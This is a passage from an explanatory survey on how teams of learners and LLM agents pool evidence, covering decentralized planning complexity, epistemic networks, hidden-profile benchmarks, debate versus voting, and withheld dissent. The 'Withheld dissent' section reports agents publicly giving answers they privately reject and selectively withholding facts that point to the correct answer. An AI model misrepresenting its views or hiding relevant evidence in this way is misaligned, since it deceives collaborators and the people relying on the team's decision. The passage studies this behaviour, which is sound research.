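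On the ten routes, it took 100,000 optimistic learners to match the average regret of 100 learners with seeds. In a harder test, 10,000 learners looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network. Optimistic learners had 50% more total regret than learners with seeds, and learners that redrew at every step had 191% more than learners with seeds.

With seed sampling, learners don't need to announce their plans, but they don't divide the work perfectly. If ten learners choose independently among ten equally promising routes, they cover 6.5 of them on average, while learners that chose in turn and announced their choices would cover all ten. The evidence for seed sampling in this work comes from simulations rather than a proof of efficiency. The method also assumes that every learner faces an identical environment, as *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024)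 points out.

### Sequential decisions with and without messages

A team that makes a long series of decisions has to plan for what its members will see later as well as what they know now. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, consider teams whose members share a single goal and a correct model of the world. They prove that no communication policy is better than sending every observation if messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and without errors. Learners that have all the observations can work out what each of them would have known under any other policy and act as they would have acted under it. The team therefore faces the same problem as a single agent that receives all the observations and controls all the actions.

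This is consistent with the example of the two inspectors, who shared everything and still went to the same machine, because they planned separately. Pynadath and Tambe's learners follow a joint policy, which specifies an action for each of them for every possible shared history. If each inspector had worked out the best assignment for the pair and carried out its own part, they would have matched the central planner without further messages. They would only have needed a rule for ties, such as who takes which machine.

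Without communication, finding the best joint policy is much harder. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is NEXP-complete even for two learners. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so neither does this one. For NP-hard problems in general, this is only a conjecture.

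The problem is difficult because the learners must coordinate their plans without being able to tell each other what they observe. After ten yes-or-no observations, a learner could have any of 1,024 histories. With two possible actions, there are 2^1024 ways to assign actions to those histories. A single agent can consider only the history it has seen, but here one learner's best action depends on what the other would do after each history that other learner might have seen.

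The proof turns this into a puzzle about tiling a huge board, with rules about which tiles may be next to each other. Each learner gets a random square from the process and must name a tile for it without knowing the other learner's square. They can be sure of never breaking a rule only if they agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board. The board's size can be written in a few digits, but the number of squares grows exponentially with the number of digits.

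Pynadath and Tambe show how the difficulty depends on communication and on what the learners can observe:

| Messages | Each learner sees the full state | Observations together reveal the state | State uncertain even with all observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or at a cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time and those in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. These results cover decisions over a limited number of steps. When sending a message carries a penalty, the learners must also decide when a message is worth sending, so in general the problem is as hard as with no messages. Even P-complete problems can be impractical to solve, because the time depends on the number of states, which may be enormous.

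### When more communication makes experimenters less reliable

A group that shares all its results can also stop experimenting too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) considers medical researchers who choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Only trials of the new treatment provide information about it, and each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better at the time.

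In his example, four researchers initially give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get slightly discouraging results, each of which is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. If everyone hears both results, the four probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. This happens with probability 0.16. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard the other tester's result, she would still have given the new treatment a 56% chance and continued using it.

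Zollman simulated groups of different sizes, with 10,000 runs for each network. Groups in a ring, where each researcher hears only two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard everyone, but took longer. He also compared all possible networks of up to six researchers. Four of the five most reliable six-member networks had so few links that removing any link would have split the group. When only one researcher was still trying the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody trying it in the next round.

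The researchers interpret the pooled results correctly, but they can give up too early because they ignore the value of further trials. A single researcher with all the data who chose treatments in the same shortsighted way could make the same mistake. A central planner who cared about future patients might continue the trials even at a 46% chance. Limited communication helps by keeping opinions different, so that someone is likely to continue.

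*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reports that the effect also appears only when the treatments are very hard to tell apart. In the standard simulations, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher runs 1,000 trials per round, which gives a typical sampling error of 1.6 percentage points, or 16 times the difference between the treatments. For ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5% and above.

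Larger groups also benefit less from limited communication. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, fully connected groups found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and rings in 100%, but the fully connected groups took 20 rounds on average and the rings took 1,977. Limited communication helped more when batches of trials were smaller, because misleading results were more common. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the fully connected group more reliable in this model, but they found no difference over most of the range they tested.

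They suggest better remedies than withholding results, such as having researchers keep investigating both treatments or requiring more data before drawing a conclusion. In a related model, researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse, and well-connected groups do better than rings if researchers do this often enough. In a later overview, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that the benefit of diversity depends on how difficult the problem is, and reports that limiting information sometimes helped groups of people perform better in laboratory search tasks.

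Such remedies are harder to apply when the learners don't fully share the same aims. Zollman explains that exploration is then a public good, because the explorer bears the loss and everyone benefits from the result. Suppose a doctor who runs a trial loses 1 unit, and the trial gives each of ten doctors information worth 0.3 units. The group would gain 3 units and lose 1, so a central planner would run the trial. But no doctor would run it for their own benefit, and each would rather wait for someone else's results.

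## Teams of language models

Language models can write to one another in ordinary language, so they don't have to reduce their evidence to a probability or a verdict. Each member of a team could send every relevant fact to one model, which would then have the same information as a single model given all the facts. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare teams with a single model given all the facts. The models tested range from small ones released in 2024 or earlier to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the gap between the team and the single model may differ for later models. The single model also only approximates centralised inference, because it can reason badly about the facts it is given.

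### Hidden profiles

The standard test is the hidden profile, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 in research on human groups. The facts that every member has favour a wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu and colleagues of 65 such studies. Groups talked much more about facts that all members had than about facts only one member had, and they found the right option far less often than groups in which every member had all the facts.

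*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four team members choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

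The private facts are complements. A high river is much more alarming to someone who knows about the dam, so neither fact alone gives its holder a strong reason to change their mind or mention it.

On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for an agent with all the facts.

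Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one team member's share of them. Across 15 models, teams reached 30.1% accuracy, while single models with all the facts reached 80.7%. The best team, made up of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67.1%, which was 31 points below the same model with all the facts. Larger teams gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven, although the tasks differed.

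To find the step at which teams fail, the researchers made every member's first message contain all its facts. On 18 tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-4.1 teams from 3.7% to 92.6% and those of Gemini-2.5-Flash teams from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could combine the facts once they had them, but they didn't share them on their own. Asking them to share everything helped less, raising the scores of GPT-4.1 teams from 23.3% to 46.7% on the three original tasks.

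Text can carry all the facts, so this failure comes from the models rather than from a limit on what they can send. It also involves a difference between HiddenBench and the agreement theorems, which assume that learners know how the evidence is divided. The HiddenBench agents were not told that their information differed. Such an agent treats four votes for East Town as four separate judgements, although all four rest on the same shared facts, so it counts those facts several times. The team then stops talking because it agrees. Near agreement is a reliable sign of accuracy when facts are substitutes, but these facts are complements.

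### Facts in real documents

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, built similar tests from contracts, regulations, company filings, biomedical papers and source code. They first had to identify the facts on which each decision depends:

1. For a question with a known correct decision, they used the source's annotations and the reasoning behind the decision to select candidate passages.
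2. Models checked that the candidates together supported the decision.
3. Models then removed one candidate at a time, and the researchers kept those whose absence left the decision unsupported or unresolved.

Human annotators audited the facts, and GPT-5.5 had to reach the right decision at least once when it had all of them.

Park and colleagues gave language models tasks that require combining several facts. In one task, which is to calculate payroll tax, a necessary fact is that George received $5,012. They first gave all the facts to one model, then gave each fact to a different member of a team, and finally gave each member a longer excerpt that contained its fact. Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the facts were split across a team, and by a further 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in the excerpts.

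The 22.9 points include more than failures to pass facts on, because the coordinator in this comparison also has to decide whom to question and make the final decision from the replies. The tests are also harsh by design, because every fact is necessary. If a team passes on each of five facts 95% of the time, independently, it has all five only 77% of the time. With the factory sensors, a missing report would only make the estimate somewhat less accurate.

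Some of the losses came from the coordinator's questions. In finance tasks where each member had one fact, a team whose coordinator chose the speakers did 17.8 points worse than a team that took turns. The deficit grew to 31.4 points when one member held all the facts but one. That member nearly always spoke, but it answered only the narrow question the coordinator had asked. When the researchers replayed these conversations with the same speakers, the extra loss was 15.5 points with the original questions and 5.9 with questions that listed the topics of each member's facts and asked for evidence on each. The extra loss disappeared when they replaced the question with a simple invitation to contribute.

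Irrelevant messages did even more harm. In the tax tasks, some members had pages of source material but no necessary facts, and they still wrote messages about that material. Teams in which one member held nearly all the facts succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted the messages from members without necessary facts and had the model decide again, success rose to 68.9%. Extra evidence cannot hurt, on average, a central learner that uses correct likelihoods, so the deciding model must have given this material the wrong weight. The experiment doesn't show whether the content of the messages or their length caused the error.

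Short messages can also hurt a team's performance by themselves. On two sets of legal tasks, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time with a limit of 32 tokens per message (a token is a word or part of one) and 78.6% with a limit of 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

Park and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the final decision. On new finance questions for teams of four, the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and every member spoke in 82.5% of conversations, up from 62.5%. To find the source of the gain, the researchers had the original and trained models each make decisions from both models' conversations on validation questions. The trained model's conversations raised the score by about seven points whichever model decided, while using the trained model to decide made no significant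 difference. The gain from training carried over to contract questions, where the score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%, but barely to merger agreements, where it rose from 5.1% to 5.6%.

### Lost evidence and misread evidence

TeamGym and HiddenBench compare teams of language models with a single model. Chu and Shen used small artificial tasks in which they could calculate the pooled posterior exactly, so they could distinguish information lost in the message from information a model misread. They tested two versions of Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a small Gemma model.

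In the first task, three agents each see a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same public inspection. These readings are conditionally independent, so pooling that corrects for the shared evidence should be exact. With both Qwen models, it matched the pooled posterior in all 32 cases. When the inspection was right 75% of the time, the expected log loss was 0.398 with the correction. Without it, the loss was 0.638, not much better than the 0.693 from always reporting 50%.

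The larger Qwen model's results on the other two tasks were:

| Task and message | Correct | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: probabilities, combined by corrected pooling | 44 of 60 | Limit of the message |
| Matching: specifications, sent by a fixed rule | 60 of 60 | None |
| Matching: facts that agents chose during a discussion | 53 of 60 | A necessary fact left out |
| Lookup: entries sent without knowing the code, up to 64 tokens | 74 of 100 | Limit of the message |
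| Lookup: code first, then the entry, up to 64 tokens | 100 of 100 | None |
| Lookup: complete table of 1,024 entries, up to 256 tokens | 22 of 25 | Reader's mistake |

The matching task adds capacity and temperature ratings to the example of the customer who ordered a connector. The Qwen models reported exactly correct probabilities, so the format caused all 16 errors with pooling. Conditional independence given the answer fails here, as it does in the parity problem. Answering "incompatible" every time would be right for 46 of the 64 combinations, which is about as good as the pooled reports.

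Chu and Shen then varied the reporting loss. Each of two agents had a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code, and the code gave a clue only when both bits were known. The penalty for pooling was the extra log loss from combining probabilities instead of reading all the facts. For the larger model, this penalty was within 0.020 nats of the theoretical reporting loss in all nine settings. In three settings the full evidence was equally informative, but the reporting losses were 0.074, 0.306 and 0.393 nats. The measured penalties were 0.069, 0.325 and 0.393 nats, so the penalty varied with what the reports left out and not with the difficulty of the question. For the 9-billion-parameter model, errors in estimating probabilities and reading evidence obscured this relation.

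In the lookup task, one agent holds a table that gives a yes-or-no decision for each error code, and a second agent knows which code is needed. If the first agent must send its message without knowing the code, the message must in theory grow in proportion to the table. If the second agent speaks first, it can name one of 64 codes in six bits, and the first can answer in one bit. Under the 64-token limit, the one-way message included the needed entry in only 29 of 100 cases, and the second agent had to guess in the rest.

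For tables of up to 64 entries, this advantage disappeared when the table holder wrote the entries in hexadecimal, a more compact notation. The whole table then fitted into 64 tokens, and both methods answered all 50 test cases correctly. Asking first also took more computing. It delivered less than half as many tokens but used 2.6 times as many in total, because it needed three model calls instead of one.

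Even a complete message doesn't guarantee the right answer. With 1,024 entries, the reader received the compact table in full but still got three of 25 cases wrong. With a larger allowance for reasoning, the same model answered all 25 correctly from the same messages. Gemma failed at an earlier step, because the agent with the code left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges. With Gemma, asking first led to only 35 correct answers out of 50, compared with 37 for the one-way message. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the entry arrived.

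The errors in the matching discussion came partly from the rules. The first speaker had room for its three relevant facts, but its instructions suggested sending at most two.

### Debate without private evidence

In many systems, all the agents see the same question and evidence, and they debate their answers over several rounds. Because they have no separate evidence to pool, debate can help only by correcting errors in reasoning.

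Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that under simple assumptions it doesn't help on average. They describe an agent's belief as a set of counts. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. When it hears a peer's answer, it adds one to the matching count. If its peer is also right 60% of the time, its belief rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4. The average is

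0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

so on average the belief stays where it was. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. The counts still grow, so the agents become more certain without becoming more accurate. This is the same double counting as in Deshpande and colleagues' coin example.

The proof assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent, and that the agent counts their answers without judging their arguments. It doesn't apply to agents that can recognise a correct argument, or to teams whose members have private evidence.

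A majority vote can help even when debate doesn't. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues compared five-agent votes with nine forms of debate on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter model on two of the benchmarks.

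The researchers also tried to break the martingale. Preventing agents from abandoning a correct answer raised the Qwen average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. Having agents adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time raised it to 75.8%, still below the simple vote.

Voting removes only errors that the voters don't share, so it relies on a form of conditional independence. Copies of one model differ by chance, so a vote among more copies converges on that model's most likely answer, right or wrong. Using different models helps less when their errors are correlated, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that they often are. If two models erred at random on questions with four options, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time when both were wrong. One pair from different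 companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing the most accurate models for a team can make their votes less independent.

Checking the evidence behind each report can help when voting fails. In one of Han's tests, several reports repeated the same misleading cue, and neither voting nor free discussion corrected the error. A team of 8-billion-parameter models that checked each report against the original record was 68 points more accurate than a 70-billion-parameter model that didn't.

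### Withheld dissent

Agents may also state an answer that they wouldn't give in private. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this for a question with two possible answers. When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it repeats the majority's answer with probability c, and then adopts that answer as its own with probability a. If it doesn't repeat the majority's answer, it states its own view, and it may reconsider when it sees others disagree.

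Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, a fraction ca of the correct agents fall silent and change their minds. The correct agents who speak up, a fraction 1 − c, win over others at a net rate γ, which is positive if reconsidering leads to the right answer more often than the wrong one. The correct minority is therefore multiplied each round by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ,

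and it grows only if c is below

c* = γ/(γ + a).

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, a correct minority can win only if agents withhold dissent less than 55% of the time. If reconsidering is as likely to lead to the wrong answer as the right one, γ is zero and the minority cannot grow. This is close to Choi and colleagues' martingale.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models in August and September 2026 by asking each agent for a public answer and a separate private one. On their own hidden-profile task, the further c was above c*, the less discussion improved on the initial vote. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but was unclear on a benchmark of multi-step questions. Forcing agents always to follow the majority removed almost all of the gain. Forbidding them to withhold dissent raised the gain only for gpt-4o-mini, because the other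 three models in that experiment already gave mostly the same answers in public and in private.

In theory, a message should depend on its sender's own evidence, and that condition fails here. An agent that repeats the majority's answer regardless of what it thinks adds no information, like the third inspector in the herding example. But that inspector reasoned correctly from the earlier verdicts, whereas these agents publicly gave answers they privately rejected.

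Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer. They also tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold facts that pointed to the correct one. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The formula leaves out this sharing of facts, so it underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. Teams often recovered when a model revealed a hidden clue.

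### Choosing who speaks next

The teams in HiddenBench improved under a few simple rules. In two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 teams rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, although nobody told them that their facts differed. Instructing one agent to disagree was less reliable. On the three original tasks, it raised GPT-4.1 teams from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash teams from 88.9% to 30.6%.

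In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) choose each step of the agents' conversation based on its current state. After every message, the agents report their probabilities, and a controller measures how uncertain they are, how much they disagree and whether the last message added anything new. If the team is confident but has heard little new evidence, the controller asks the agent whose view is furthest from the group's to challenge the leading answer. If the messages are repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. Some versions also decide when to stop and vote, which should happen only when confidence is high, disagreement is low and recent evidence supports the answer.

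On HiddenBench tasks with 12 models, fixed turn-taking averaged 26% and a controller with simple threshold rules averaged 83%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro teams rose from 43% to 100%. The controllers' scores are multiples of 1/45 and the comparison scores are multiples of 1/195, so the two probably come from different numbers of runs. The method's statistical guarantee covers only how much each step improves the controller's own measure of the conversation, not whether the final answer is right.

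A simpler approach is to make sure in advance that every fact will arrive. In another of Han's tests, 16 clues together identify one of 12 answers. Several agents copy their clues into a shared table, and a program checks each entry against the original. Accuracy was 26% when the table held 36% of the decisive clues on average. Accuracy rose to 96% with 76% of the clues and to 100% with all of them.

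For 11 of the 12 models, Babu and colleagues' teams with the best controller matched or beat agents that had all the facts and answered in a single round. No team can beat the pooled posterior on average, so the fully informed agents must have made poor use of their facts. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that teams of some weaker models matched or beat a single model with all the information. In one task, three agents divided up jobs under resource limits that no one agent could see in full. GPT-5.1 teams achieved 80% of the best possible score, compared with 92% for a single model with all the information. But when GPT-4.1-mini had help from a solver program, teams achieved 68% and the single model 45%. The single model broke the resource limits in about half of its plans and the team in a fifth. Discussion gave the team's agents a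 chance to notice such errors. The researchers had turned off the models' internal reasoning, which may have made these errors more common.
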